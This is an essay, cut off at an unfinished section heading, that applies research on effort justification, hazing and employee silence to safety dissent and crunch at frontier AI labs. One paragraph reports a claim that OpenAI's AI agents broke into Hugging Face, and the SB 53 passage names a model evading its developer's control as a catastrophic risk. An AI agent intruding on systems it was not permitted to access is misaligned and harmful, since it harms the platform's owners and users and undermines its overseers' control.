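# Why harmful workplace rituals persist and what that predicts for safety norms at AI labs

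## Practices that most insiders dislike and keep

Organizations often keep practices that most of their members would privately be glad to lose, such as very long hours, harsh initiations and silence in front of superiors. Miller (2023), in *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, traces the study of this mismatch to the social psychologist Floyd Allport. In 1924 Allport described an "illusion of universality of opinions", which arises because people have to infer what everybody else thinks from limited evidence and can get it wrong. Other researchers have since offered rival explanations, and a remedy that works if one explanation is right can do nothing if another is.

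Suppose a team of eight in an accounting firm usually finishes the day's work by six, but nobody leaves before the manager, who goes home at about half past eight. For those two and a half hours, people answer stray emails and reread documents that don't need it. Although seven of the eight would tell a stranger in private that they'd rather be at home, and the manager might well say the same, they all stay again the next evening.

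As Miller frames it, the puzzle is why a group's most common behavior conflicts with the attitude most of its members hold. One person staying late against their own wishes is easy to explain, because they want a promotion or don't want a fight. It also wouldn't be strange for a minority to keep quiet about an unpopular preference.

Researchers are studying long hours in professional firms for this reason. *Locked In* (Chinni, 2026) summarizes work by Ioana Lupu and Shanming Liu of ESSEC Business School on why professionals comply with extreme hours. Earlier research pointed to "technocratic" controls, which regulate how people use their time, and "socio-ideological" controls, which work through culture and values. Lupu and Liu add that people adjust to the rhythm of the organization's work. All three explanations could apply to the eight accountants, who fill in timesheets, see themselves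 as people who stay late, and are by now used to spending their evenings at the office.

### Harmful rituals and merely unpleasant work

A harmful workplace ritual is a recurring practice that a group expects its members to follow, that harms them or other people, and whose stated purpose does not explain why the group keeps it. The last condition excludes practices like an on-call rota, in which engineers take turns carrying a phone at night in case a server fails. Hardly anyone likes waking at three in the morning, but servers do fail and somebody has to fix them. If the failures stopped for good, the team would probably scrap the rota within a month. Accountants who stay until half past eight even in a week with no client work do meet the condition, because the work doesn't explain why they stay.

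A rough test of whether a practice is kept for its stated purpose is whether it would end if that purpose disappeared. The test is rough because many practices serve their stated purpose only partly. Working late may get real work done in tax season but not in July.

This section uses "ritual" loosely and without implying criticism. Smith and Stewart, in *Organizational Rituals*, place workplace activities on a spectrum from "full" rituals to "ritual-like" ones, which have fewer and weaker ritual features but happen more often. Staying late with nothing to do is at the ritual-like end because it has no ceremony or script. Some workplace rituals do people good, so a claim that a particular ritual is harmful needs evidence. Larsen (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Potential Functions of Rituals and Ritual-like Activities*, found that purposefully designed group rituals can foster togetherness,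 joy and energy.

### Three quantities that tell the explanations apart

A *private attitude* is what a member would say about a practice if nothing depended on the answer. What an accountant tells the manager doesn't meet that condition, and even a staff survey doesn't if people suspect their replies can be traced.

A *perceived norm* is a member's belief about what most colleagues think of the practice, not about what they do. All eight accountants can see that everyone stays, but they may be wrong about why.

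The *cost of deviating alone* is the penalty one member faces for stopping while the rest carry on, such as a colder manager, a worse review, or a joke about part-timers. If all eight left at six, the manager could hardly mark every one of them down, so a penalty that would frighten someone acting alone might shrink to almost nothing.

These quantities are easier to define than to tell apart. An accountant who believes that her colleagues value the late evenings will also expect them to think less of her for leaving. Her belief about the norm increases the penalty she fears, whatever the actual penalty is. Since nobody leaves early, nobody learns what the actual penalty is. A careful study would measure the feared and actual penalties separately.

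Three teams of eight might all stay late for different reasons and look the same from outside. Suppose someone polls each team anonymously and reads out the totals. In the first team, seven people want to go home, but each had believed that nearly everyone else was happy to stay. Once they hear the totals, the late evenings might end within days. In the second, seven people also want to go home, but everybody already knew because they complain about it at lunch. They stay because the firm promotes one of them each year and uses hours to break ties, so hearing the totals changes nothing. They need a rule, or an agreement that all of them can trust. In the third, six people like the late evenings, and the question becomes how they came to like them.

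Researchers have proposed six main explanations for practices of this kind:

- Effort justification means that people come to value something more because they suffered or worked hard to get it.
- Hazing, which means imposing costs on newcomers that do not appear relevant to the group's work, as a condition of full membership, may last because it does something useful for the group, such as putting off people who would take the benefits and leave.
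- Pluralistic ignorance is a state in which most members privately reject a norm and wrongly believe that most others accept it.
- False enforcement happens when people punish others for breaking a norm that they themselves privately reject, in order to look sincere.
- A rat race is a competition in which each person or firm does more than all would prefer, because doing less alone brings a penalty.
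- Employee silence, the withholding of a concern about work from people who could act on it, leaves a bad practice in place because those people never hear the objection.

The explanations imply different readings on the three quantities, though the fit is loose in places.

| Explanation | Private attitude | Perceived norm | Cost of deviating alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort justification | Favorable among those who have paid the price | Roughly accurate | May be small |
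| Hazing that serves the group | Mixed; established members may approve | Roughly accurate | Exclusion from full membership |
| Pluralistic ignorance | Unfavorable | Wrong: members think colleagues approve | Perhaps more feared than real |
| False enforcement | Unfavorable | Wrong, and each punishment helps to keep it wrong | Real |
| Rat race | Unfavorable | Can be perfectly accurate | Real, and well known |
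| Employee silence | Worried or unfavorable | Accurate or not | Depends on how superiors react, which employees often have to guess |

Several rows can apply to the same workplace. But pluralistic ignorance, unlike a rat race, requires people to be wrong about what their colleagues think, so two survey questions would help a lot to tell them apart: "What do you think of this?" and "What do most of your colleagues think of it?"

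### What the terms mean at a frontier AI lab

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. California's Senate Bill 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, defines a similar term, "frontier developer", as one that has trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenues above $500 million in the preceding year, counting its affiliates. The law requires a state department to review the definitions every year because fixed thresholds go out of date.

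Crunch, a term common in the video game industry, is a period of greatly extended hours before a deadline or release. Cote and Harris's *Inevitable or Exploitative?* describes it as excessive and often unpaid overtime. Their earlier article, *‘Weekends became something other people did’* (2021), says that crunch is meant to speed up lagging projects and that it persists despite the many ways it harms developers. At an AI lab, crunch can happen even when no project is late. Gizmodo reported engineer Calvin French-Owen's recollections of working on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The team went from the first line of code to a public launch in seven weeks, and French-Owen remembered working until eleven or midnight on most nights, and on most weekends, "because every week counted."

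A deference norm is a shared expectation that people will not openly contradict those above them. For example, a researcher might think that the safety tests on a new model ended too early, but the head of the project opens the meeting by calling the release date settled. If the researcher and two colleagues with the same doubt say nothing, the head of the project leaves believing that everyone agreed. Some deference is useful, since a company that never settles any decision will not get much done. It becomes a harmful ritual when people withhold objections that the person in charge needs to hear.

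Safety dissent is an employee's objection, made inside or outside the company, that its AI work is too dangerous or too little checked. It can be a doubtful remark in a launch meeting or a letter to a newspaper. The special whistleblower protections in California's law are narrower, covering only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Their concern must involve either a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", which the statute defines as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model evading its developer's control. A product engineer who voices a general feeling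 that the company is moving too fast is a safety dissenter, but would have to rely on California's ordinary whistleblower law for protection.

Deviating alone can be very expensive at a lab, because employees hold so much of their wealth in company shares. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million in vested equity at risk when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

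### Why outsiders care whether objections surface

If accountants stay late for no reason, they and their families bear most of the burden. An unspoken objection at a frontier lab could affect people outside the lab, who can see very little of what happens there. In the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar et al., 2024), thirteen current and former lab employees wrote that the companies hold substantial non-public information about their systems' capabilities and risks. They argued that without effective government oversight of these companies, staff are "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". All four signers who worked at OpenAI at the time withheld their names, which suggests how hard it is to observe private attitudes at a lab from outside.

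Public policy relies on the same people. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that under California's law, the companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check the claims. An employee who knows that a disclosure is too optimistic is well placed to help check it. Other checks are still being developed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* on December 4 that a White House task force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Congress also had before it three serious proposals for a federal regulator of advanced AI.

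Companies do not always volunteer bad news. Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026) write in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, and that OpenAI disclosed its part only after Hugging Face announced the breach. By their account, OpenAI also kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. The three are advocates who help AI whistleblowers speak out, and they were arguing a case. But if their timeline is right, an insider was the person most likely to raise the alarm during those weeks.

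This argument doesn't depend on dissenters being right. Some secrecy is also legitimate, and the signers of the 2024 letter accepted limits to protect trade secrets. But outsiders need to hear objections to judge them, and they also need to know how to interpret a lack of objections. Silence from two thousand employees is reassuring only if they would have spoken up when worried.

### Dislike and harm need separate proof

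Whether insiders dislike an exhausting practice and whether it does damage are separate questions that need separate evidence. People dislike the on-call rota, for example, but it is useful. A team could also love its release sprints even if they left too little time for testing.

Insiders' opinions of a practice are a poor substitute for measuring its harm. Guadalupe, Pollenne and Snellman (2024) used survey data from business schools to measure how competitive and individualistic each school's norms were. Scholars in the most competitive environments reported much lower wellbeing and produced less research, of lower quality. Competitive norms did not promote "star" performers either, yet scholars believed that such environments made them more productive. These are correlations, so the norms may not have caused the poor results (a struggling department might become competitive). They are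 still a good reason for caution when somebody at a lab says that long hours speed up the research, because that person may sincerely believe it and be wrong.

Nor can we assume that insiders dislike a harmful practice. *Investigating Development Crunch in Games and its Impact on Creative Expression* (2025) notes that game developers often credit the extra work of crunch with features that made a game succeed, such as the Zombies mode in *Call of Duty: World at War*. Cote, interviewed for Conversations in Game Studies, a series of talks with researchers, describes developers who distinguish "good crunch" from "bad crunch". At the AI labs, some people are plainly enthusiastic. PYMNTS's *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams*, a summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report, quotes Josh Batson, a research scientist at Anthropic, calling the subject "the most interesting scientific question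 in the world right now." The same report mentions researchers who have become multimillionaires, several of whom said they had no time to enjoy their wealth. Someone who knowingly accepts that trade has made a choice that outsiders may find odd, but is not an example of the puzzle of why people keep practices they dislike.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested that people instead complain publicly about things they privately like. Tangermann (2026), in *Sam Altman Says Even the Power of AI Will Never Lead to...*, reports Altman's prediction that people in a world with superintelligent AI will be busier than they expected and will complain about it, "but secretly we're going to be happy." Altman was talking about society at large, offered no measurements, and runs a company that profits from hard work. His suggestion is still coherent, though, and only evidence about private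 attitudes could refute it.

French-Owen's account of the Codex sprint shows how hard that evidence can be to interpret. He called it probably the hardest he had worked in nearly a decade. Entrepreneur's *Here’s What It’s Like to Work at OpenAI* quotes the same blog post, which he wrote after leaving the company, about being one of the seventeen people who built the product: "I’m not sure I’ve ever worked on something so impactful in my life." He may be describing Codex's actual value, but a person might also come to feel this way after seven weeks of late nights, whatever the product was worth.

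## Effort justification: valuing what one has suffered for

The idea of effort justification comes from Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding two conflicting thoughts. According to Festinger, people want to get rid of this discomfort and can do so by changing one of the thoughts.

Suppose an engineer gave up eight weekends to earn a place on a team, and the team turns out to be dull. Her belief that she gave up a lot to join conflicts with her belief that the team isn't very good. She can't take the weekends back. She could decide that they weren't so bad, which would be easy after one weekend but is hard after eight. Her opinion of the team is easier to change because it is vague. She starts to notice how clever her colleagues are and stops noticing how long the meetings last. The more she gave up, the harder it is to believe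 that the sacrifice was small, so her liking for the team should rise with the sacrifice.

Aronson and Mills made this argument about initiations in *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (1959). In *The Effect of Perceived Effort on Reward Valuation* (2020), Harmon-Jones, Clarke and colleagues describe the conflict a little differently, as one between having suffered and preferring not to suffer. In their version, the effect can occur even if the team isn't disappointing.

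Either way, the argument holds only if the engineer gave up her weekends more or less freely, since an order from her boss or a big enough bonus would explain the sacrifice whatever she thought of the team. She must also believe that her place on the team depended on giving them up because, as Harmon-Jones and colleagues note, earlier research found the effect only when people thought the reward depended on their effort.

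### The 1959 experiment

Aronson and Mills tested the theory by assigning people to initiations at random. They pointed out that only people who badly want to join a club will put up with a harsh initiation, so such a club would have keener members even if the initiation did nothing to them. Comparing existing clubs therefore would not show whether harsh initiations make members like their club more.

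The subjects were 63 college women, 21 in each of three conditions, who had signed up for discussions on the psychology of sex. The experimenter told each woman that she was replacing a member of an existing group, whose members sat in separate rooms and talked over headphones so that nobody would feel shy. Women in the control condition joined straight away. The others first had to take an "embarrassment test", reading aloud while the experimenter watched for blushing and hesitation. In the mild condition they read five words related to sex, such as "virgin" and "petting". In the severe condition they read twelve obscene words and two vivid sex scenes from contemporary novels. Everyone who took the test passed. The experimenter also said that the existing members had joined before the test was introduced, so that no woman would like them for having been through the same ordeal.

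Each woman then listened to a tape of three undergraduates discussing sexual behavior in animals, believing it was a live meeting. Aronson and Mills had made the discussion as dull as they could. The speakers mumbled, contradicted themselves and left sentences unfinished. The experimenter asked the woman just to listen this time because she hadn't done the assigned reading, so she never found out that nobody could answer her. Afterwards she rated the discussion on nine scales and the people in it on eight, each running from 0 to 15.

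| Average rating | No initiation | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion (maximum 135) | 80.2 | 81.8 | 97.6 |
| Participants (maximum 120) | 89.9 | 89.3 | 97.7 |
| Total (maximum 255) | 166.7 | 171.1 | 195.3 |

The severe group's total was 24 points above the mild group's, or about 1.4 points per scale. This gap is roughly three quarters of a standard deviation, which is large for social psychology, and chance alone would produce one this large less than one time in twenty. (The control group's two subtotals add up to 170.1, not the printed 166.7, but the severe group is well ahead on either figure.) The mild initiation had no measurable effect, which Aronson and Mills thought was because it was too small an investment to need justifying. Most of the severe group's gain was in ratings of the discussion. For ratings of the participants alone, the difference between severe and mild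 was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

### Rival readings and the electric shocks

Reading sex scenes to a stranger has effects besides suffering, and the British Psychological Society's *The initiation ceremony experiments* (2015) lists several that could produce the same result without dissonance. The scenes might have aroused the women or made them curious about the group. If they were dreading an embarrassing discussion, a boring one would have been a relief. Almost anything might have seemed pleasant compared with the reading. They had also just passed a difficult test, and their pride in passing might have made them like the group more.

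Gerard and Mathewson tried to rule out such alternatives in *The effects of severity of initiation on liking for a group* (1966). They replaced the sexual material with electric shocks, given as part of a supposed test of objectivity. According to the British Psychological Society's account, participants were sprayed with perfume from the ceiling, looked at paintings by Picasso and Matisse, listened to a gunfight, and then received three shocks fifteen seconds apart. Half received strong shocks, which most of them called extremely unpleasant, and half received weak ones. Everyone then heard a worthless taped discussion about cheating in college.

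The experiment also differed from the 1959 one in two ways. Gerard and Mathewson recruited half the participants for a discussion club and half for an ordinary psychology experiment, so only the club recruits believed they were suffering to get in. They also told some participants they had passed the test and others they had failed.

Strong shocks raised the ratings of the group among the club recruits but not among the others. Relief and contrast should have affected both sets of ratings, since all the participants felt the same shocks and then heard the same tape. Pride explains the result even less well, because participants who were told they had passed rated the group lower than those who were told they had failed. This is the best evidence for effort justification because it shows that pain raises liking only when people must endure it to join.

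*Justification of Effort by Humans and Pigeons* suggests a newer form of the contrast explanation, in which a reward looks better because it follows something unpleasant. It reports similar effects in pigeons, which presumably don't justify their behavior to themselves. This explanation may well be true of pigeons, and sometimes of people, but it doesn't easily explain why the shocks made no difference to people who weren't joining anything.

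### Later experiments

Later researchers have had more trouble finding the effect. Hautaluoma and Spungin (1974), in *Effects of Initiation Severity and Interest on Group Attitudes*, varied the severity of the initiation for men and women who differed in how much they wanted to join. The women liked the group's members most after a severe initiation, but the men did not, and they were least interested in continuing with the group after a severe one. One experiment can't establish a sex difference, but Aronson and Mills tested only women, so their result may not extend to men.

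Kamau (2012), in *What Does Being Initiated Severely Into a Group do?*, repeated the 1959 experiment with seventy people, but rewarded about half of them just for completing the initiation. The reward should have reduced their dissonance by giving them an outside reason to go through with it. The severe initiation did not make people identify with the group more than the mild one did, and it had no significant effect on their ratings of the discussion. The reward increased identification overall, though it made no difference after a severe initiation. The British Psychological Society objects that Kamau's initiation consisted of subtraction problems, which are hardly an ordeal. That's a fair complaint, but it also applies to the 1959 experiment, in which people read a dozen rude words aloud.

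Harmon-Jones and colleagues looked for the effect in the brain. Their 82 participants sorted numbers for small amounts of money, some by one rule and others by switching between two. An electrical brain response to winning, which tends to be larger for larger rewards, was almost identical in the two groups. Among people doing the harder task, those who found it more difficult did show a larger response, but this is a correlation, and they also made more mistakes. The harder task may have been too easy to test the effect well, since people rated its difficulty at 4.6 out of 7, against 3.7 for the easy one.

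Evidence from outside the laboratory is no more encouraging. Lodewijkx and Syroit (2001), in *Affiliation During Naturalistic Severe and Mild Initiations*, studied two Dutch student organizations and found no sign that a harsher initiation made newcomers like the group more. The main attempt to pool dissonance experiments, *A trans-paradigm theoretical synthesis of cognitive dissonance theory* (2011), covers five kinds of experiment but not effort justification. The direction of the effect may also vary. In work on economic choices, Marcowski, Białaszek and Winkielman (2025), in *Effort Can Have Positive, Negative, and Nonmonotonic Impacts on Outcome Value*, describe effort as raising the value of an outcome in some decisions and lowering it in others.

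The evidence consists of two clear positive results, both from before 1970, one positive result that held only for women, and some failures that a defender of the theory can explain away one at a time. Effort justification probably happens, but this evidence doesn't justify assuming that it is strong or that it happens to everyone.

### What the large replication tested

The largest test of dissonance theory so far used a different experiment, called induced compliance, in which researchers get people to write in favor of a position they reject and then check whether their opinions have moved toward it. According to the theory, people who felt free to refuse should feel more dissonance and shift further, because they can't blame anyone else for what they wrote.

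Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran this experiment in 39 laboratories with 4,898 students. Most labs used an increase in the students' own tuition fees as the topic. One group was told to write arguments for the increase, a second was told that writing them was entirely their choice, and a third wrote about other university policies. Being told they had a choice made students feel freer to refuse but had no effect on their opinions. On a nine-point scale of support for the increase, students given the choice averaged 2.60 and those instructed to write averaged 2.66. Those who wrote about other policies averaged 2.14, so arguing for the increase shifted opinions a little, whether or not students were told they had a choice.

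The experiment tested the claim that people change their minds more when they feel responsible for what they did. This is only an indirect test of effort justification, because the students hadn't suffered to obtain anything. But the derivation of effort justification relies on the same claim, since the engineer's weekends are supposed to bother her because she chose to give them up. The small shift might not be due to dissonance, because students may have persuaded themselves by thinking up good arguments. Among those reminded of their choice, the ones who felt most conflicted while writing ended up less favorable to the increase, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that discomfort drives the change.

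Critics replied that even the instructed students felt moderately free, so the comparison may have been too weak. In *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024), the replication team took this criticism seriously and agreed that their study had not disproved dissonance theory. But they also reviewed 104 earlier experiments of this type and found a median of 13.5 people per condition. Detecting an effect of the size typical in social psychology takes about 86 per condition, about four times the 21 that Aronson and Mills had.

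### Sunk costs and selection

In a workplace, the sunk cost fallacy can look like effort justification. It is the tendency to persist with something because of what one has already put into it, rather than what it is likely to bring. It concerns what people do, whereas effort justification concerns what they think. A manager who has spent a year on a failing project may keep it going while privately thinking it is no good. With effort justification, the manager would come to believe that the project is good, and might go on believing it after the project had ended. *Sour grapes and sweet victories* suggests a link between the two, because if effort raises the apparent value of a goal, people will then put still more effort into it. But the study found no consistent evidence that exerting more physical force made people value an item more.

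An employee who stays through a miserable year because her shares vest in March is responding to a future payment, not a sunk cost, though the two are easy to confuse. She can stay without thinking any better of the year.

Selection can produce enthusiastic veterans without changing anyone's mind. Imagine that a lab hires fifty people who love long sprints and fifty who tolerate them. Over two years, ten of the enthusiasts and forty of the others leave. Enthusiasts now make up 80% of the remaining staff, up from 50%, though nobody's feelings about sprints have changed. Random assignment in the 1959 experiment controlled for differences in who joined the group, but a company usually can't assign its staff at random, and it also loses people over time.

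### The prediction for a lab

If effort justification operates at frontier AI labs, attachment to crunch should rise with the hours a person has endured, even among people who were equally keen when they joined. Suppose two researchers give the same answers about long hours in their first week, then one joins a team that launches every few months and the other joins a team that rarely launches. Two years later, the first should view crunch more favorably than the second, and should say so even when nothing depends on the answer. If selection alone explains the attachment, the two should still agree.

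This goes further than the experiments. Aronson and Mills measured liking for the group, and nobody suggests that the women came to enjoy the embarrassment test. A researcher could likewise grow to love the lab and still hate the hours. For effort justification to improve people's opinion of crunch itself, they would have to come to believe that it works. They might, since according to *Counterfinality* an activity can seem more effective at achieving one goal because it damages another. A survey should therefore ask about the lab, the product and the hours separately.

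High pay should weaken the effect. A researcher who became a multimillionaire can explain the late nights by the money, and so has less need to believe that they were worthwhile in themselves. If dissonance is responsible, attachment should grow most among people who chose to work long hours and got little in return.

Reports of long weeks at AI companies mostly describe people at a single moment, so they can't be used to test these claims. A better test would record attitudes at entry, compare people whose hours differed for reasons unrelated to their enthusiasm, and follow up with those who quit. It would also use logged hours rather than remembered hardship, because Hautaluoma and Spungin found that the people most eager to join perceived their initiation as the most severe.

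If the prediction held, an anonymous poll would do little to end crunch, because the veterans' approval would be sincere. A lab would learn more about whether its hours made sense by asking new employees before their first launch and people who had left.

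## Hazing: what harsh initiations do for a group

Effort justification might explain why people who go through a harsh initiation end up liking the group, but not why existing members run one. Cimino, Toyokawa and colleagues (2019) point out in *Cross-Cultural and Cross-Organizational Evidence for an Evolved Hazing Motivation* that hazers can spend weeks or months of their own time mistreating people who will soon be their allies. If hazers benefit from this, they have a reason to continue whether or not the newcomers come to like the group.

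### Which harsh practices count as hazing

In *The Evolution of Hazing*, the anthropologist Aldo Cimino (2011) defines hazing as "the generation of induction costs" that do not appear to come from chance, or from testing or preparing people for what the group does. Induction costs are whatever newcomers must go through before the others treat them as legitimate members. If a men's track team makes applicants run in women's clothing, only the clothing is hazing, because running is what the team does. Making applicants hold cinder blocks for five hours would be hazing in a reading club, but not in a club that exists to do that every day. A relevant test also becomes hazing if the group makes it much more intense than its activities require.

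Cimino used the word "appear" in the definition to pick out puzzling practices without assuming they were useless. An ordeal that looks pointless may still teach something.

Military basic training is miserable, but Cimino thinks much of it makes sense as preparation. In a surgical residency, the years of hospital training after medical school, operating at four in the morning prepares residents for emergencies, but fetching the senior surgeons' lunch does not. Six hours of programming problems is a gruelling but relevant interview for a programming job, though it begins to look like hazing if the interviewers learned all they needed in the second hour. One test is whether the group would excuse somebody who had already proved the skill elsewhere.

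People who take part in hazing often don't call it that. In *Prevalence and Profiling*, Campo, Poulos and Sipple surveyed a random sample of 736 students at one university and found that 36% had taken part in hazing, though the students did not always recognize it as hazing. A survey that only asks "Do you haze?" will therefore miss much of it.

### What established members might gain

Cimino sorts a century of writing on harsh initiations into three explanations: initiations create solidarity, select committed members, or establish dominance over newcomers. In *Why hazing?*, McCreary and Schutts (2019) added a fourth, that they teach useful skills and attitudes, when they surveyed 2,833 members of an international fraternity about their motives.

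Hazers often explain hazing as a way to build solidarity. It could do so through effort justification, or because people who suffer together become friends.

A harsh initiation can select for committed members by putting off everyone else. Suppose membership is worth 100 to somebody who means to stay for years and 20 to somebody who wants a month of parties. An ordeal whose unpleasantness rates 50 on the same scale will put off only the second person, even if it has no other use. Cimino accepts that harsh initiations probably do discourage the uncommitted, but doubts that this is their main purpose. If veterans wanted to learn how much a newcomer valued the group, they would let the newcomer choose freely whether to go through with it. At "Alpha", a fraternity Cimino studied under a false name, veterans surrounded pledges (prospective members) and screamed at them until they finished. Some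 small societies also haze boys into men's associations that every male has to join, so there is nobody to screen out.

It's also odd that hazing goes only one way, since newcomers don't know whether they can trust the veterans either. Cimino cites a 1968 study of fraternities at the University of Washington, where men sometimes "traded hacks", each letting the other paddle him as a sign of trust. They seem to have done this with fellow members but not with pledges.

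A desire for dominance would explain why Alpha's veterans screamed at pledges, but not why they stopped when the hazing ended. The veterans told pledges that the hazing was "just business". Afterward, a veteran might jokingly order a new member to bring him dinner, and the new member could laugh and refuse. Veterans who had spent weeks trying to establish dominance would have no obvious reason to give most of it up.

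Cimino's own proposal, automatic accrual theory, starts from the benefits that members get as soon as they join a group, such as its prestige, its protection and the use of its house. Cimino calls these automatic benefits. Other benefits, such as a difficult skill, take time to acquire, so nobody can get them by joining and leaving immediately. A newcomer can enjoy the automatic benefits while contributing very little, and veterans will struggle to notice, because a lazy newcomer looks much like an inexperienced one. Cimino suggests that this problem recurred throughout human evolution and left people with an urge to make joining difficult. Hazing reduces what a newcomer can gain by joining and leaving quickly, and it makes those who stay do some work. It can end once the veterans know whom to trust. The theory therefore explains why hazing is coercive, one-way and temporary.

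### Testing the free-rider explanation

Cimino asked 132 California students to imagine belonging to two groups and to design an initiation for each. Some students got an arctic survival team and a team of medics in war zones, whose members depend heavily on each other. The rest got clubs for insect and stereo enthusiasts. On a scale from 0 to 4, students wanted an average stress level of 2.49 for the teams and 1.08 for the clubs. The more benefits they thought newcomers would get automatically, the more stress they wanted, but benefits that took time to acquire made no difference.

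This fits the theory, but the benefits explained only a little of the gap between the groups. When Cimino controlled for them, the standardized effect of group type fell from 0.64 to 0.53. Students may have thought that people heading for the Arctic should be tough, in which case a stressful initiation would be preparation rather than hazing.

In 2019, Cimino and colleagues addressed this problem by telling participants that the group had already tested newcomers for every skill they needed. Each participant then imagined the same group twice, once with newcomers gaining high status immediately and once with newcomers gaining nothing at first. Half the groups were arctic adventurers and half were social networkers. The participants were students in California and Japan, members of a fraternity that hazes, and members of a sorority that doesn't. The table shows average ratings on a scale from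 1 to 7. The first number in each pair is for newcomers who gained nothing at first, and the second is for newcomers who gained high status immediately.

| Sample | Harshness | Unpaid work | Control by veterans |
|---|---|---|---|
| California students (177) | 3.35, 4.98 | 4.00, 5.78 | 3.78, 5.18 |
| Hokkaido students (99) | 3.38, 5.65 | 4.43, 5.49 | 4.26, 5.34 |
| Hazing fraternity (37) | 3.73, 5.73 | 3.68, 5.70 | 3.86, 5.30 |
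| Non-hazing sorority (36) | 2.36, 3.94 | 3.03, 4.56 | 3.39, 4.89 |

Every number rose, and the group's activity had no consistent effect on the ratings. But it is hard to know how much of the rise came from an evolved urge. Participants rated both versions, and they first had to choose the one in which they would be harsher, which must have made the expected contrast fairly obvious. They could also have been following the familiar idea that people should earn good things.

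Cimino and colleagues reply that ordinary reasoning would have produced more varied answers. They also cite an online fan club for the television series *The X-Files*, whose members imagined themselves sharing an apartment. Within months, veteran members were handing newcomers a virtual toothbrush to scrub the apartment with and making them wait on a virtual block of ice. Newcomers had nothing real to exploit, so a calculated defense against free riders would have made no sense. But the fans may have been joking, or copying hazing they had heard about. Cimino and colleagues don't claim to have established that people evolved to haze.

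### Whether hazing brings a group together

Hazing groups rarely let researchers watch, but Cimino and Thomas (2022), in *Does hazing actually increase group solidarity?*, got access to an American fraternity and followed six sets of inductees between 2012 and 2014. Each induction lasted about ten weeks. The inductees filled in five anonymous surveys on how harsh and how fun the process was, and how much solidarity they felt. According to Kent State University's release, *Study of fraternity hazing reveals little connection to group solidarity* (2022), the researchers measured solidarity in seven ways so that critics couldn't say they had chosen the wrong one.

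The inductees grew closer to each other and to the chapter, but the harshness of the induction contributed little. In *Study finds hazing may not strengthen group solidarity in fraternities*, Cimino told the student reporter Mahapatra (2022) that severity was linked to slightly greater solidarity, but that this link was "dwarfed" by the effect of fun.

This is better evidence than people's memories of pledging, but it comes from one fraternity. All six sets went through that fraternity's induction, so the study compares harsher experiences with milder ones and had no unhazed group. Fun may also partly result from solidarity, since people enjoy themselves more among friends. Cimino warned against treating the study as conclusive and noted that hazing might still drive out less committed inductees without making the rest feel any closer.

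The Dutch comparison by Lodewijkx and Syroit supports the same conclusion. The harsher organization took about two hundred women to a campsite for a week, gave them new names and bag-like clothes, banned watches, and made them dig ditches and stand through roll calls of up to four hours. The milder one took 47 men and women camping, let them keep their names, and allowed alcohol and cannabis. One to two weeks after the initiations, two samples from the harsher organization rated their liking for the group at 3.96 and 4.16 out of 5, and newcomers to the milder one rated theirs at 4.12. The women in the harsh initiation were clearly more depressed, and in both organizations the more depressed newcomers liked their group less. But the organizations differed in size, politics and sex ratio, any of which could have hidden an effect of severity.

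One field study does support the idea that harsh initiations build solidarity. Keating, Pomerantz and colleagues (2005), in *Going to College and Unpacking Hazing*, surveyed 269 students in single-sex teams, fraternities, sororities and singing groups at a small American college. Harsh treatment and fun each independently predicted how important members considered their group. However, the students were recalling past initiations, and devoted members may remember theirs as tougher than they were.

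The same survey gives less support to the dominance explanation. Groups with a steeper hierarchy had milder initiations, the opposite of what Keating and colleagues expected, although these groups did make newcomers do more strange and socially deviant things. Athletes reported more pain and physical challenge, while fraternity and sorority members reported more embarrassment. This difference suggests that some initiations train people for the group's activities. If so, part of what the athletes went through may not be hazing by Cimino's definition.

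In laboratory experiments with 74 men and 37 women, Keating and colleagues also found that an uncomfortable induction made people rely more on the group's opinion. Hazing could therefore make newcomers comply without making them like the group much. Veterans might welcome that, but it would be bad for an organization that needs new people to point out mistakes.

### How hazers build a ritual

Cimino and Thomas (2026), in *Are Hazing Rituals Fungible?*, propose that hazers keep a rough running total of the discomfort they have caused and stop when it feels like enough. Humiliation, nausea and aching muscles all add to the same total, so hazers should be willing to swap one ordeal for another about equally unpleasant.

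To test this, Cimino surveyed 275 members of three fraternities and asked them to imagine running the induction at a fraternity that could never get into trouble. Members of the first fraternity generally agreed that something else could effectively replace heavy drinking, paddling, mockery while undressed or an ice bath. They then built replacements from a list of other ordeals. For three of the four original ordeals, people who rated the original as more unpleasant also tended to build a more unpleasant replacement, with correlations of 0.31 to 0.35. The correlation for paddling was 0.12, too weak to distinguish from chance.

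Members were only slightly positive about whether their replacement ordeals would work, rating them 4.6 to 4.9 on a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral. They rated much milder versions almost as high, at 4.4 to 4.5. This does not fit the theory well, because a milder ordeal should leave the total severity too low. Cimino and Thomas suspect that members gave neutral answers to avoid endorsing hazing. The theory has partial support so far. If it is right, groups at a college that bans paddling may switch to another ordeal, such as ice baths.

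### Why bans fail

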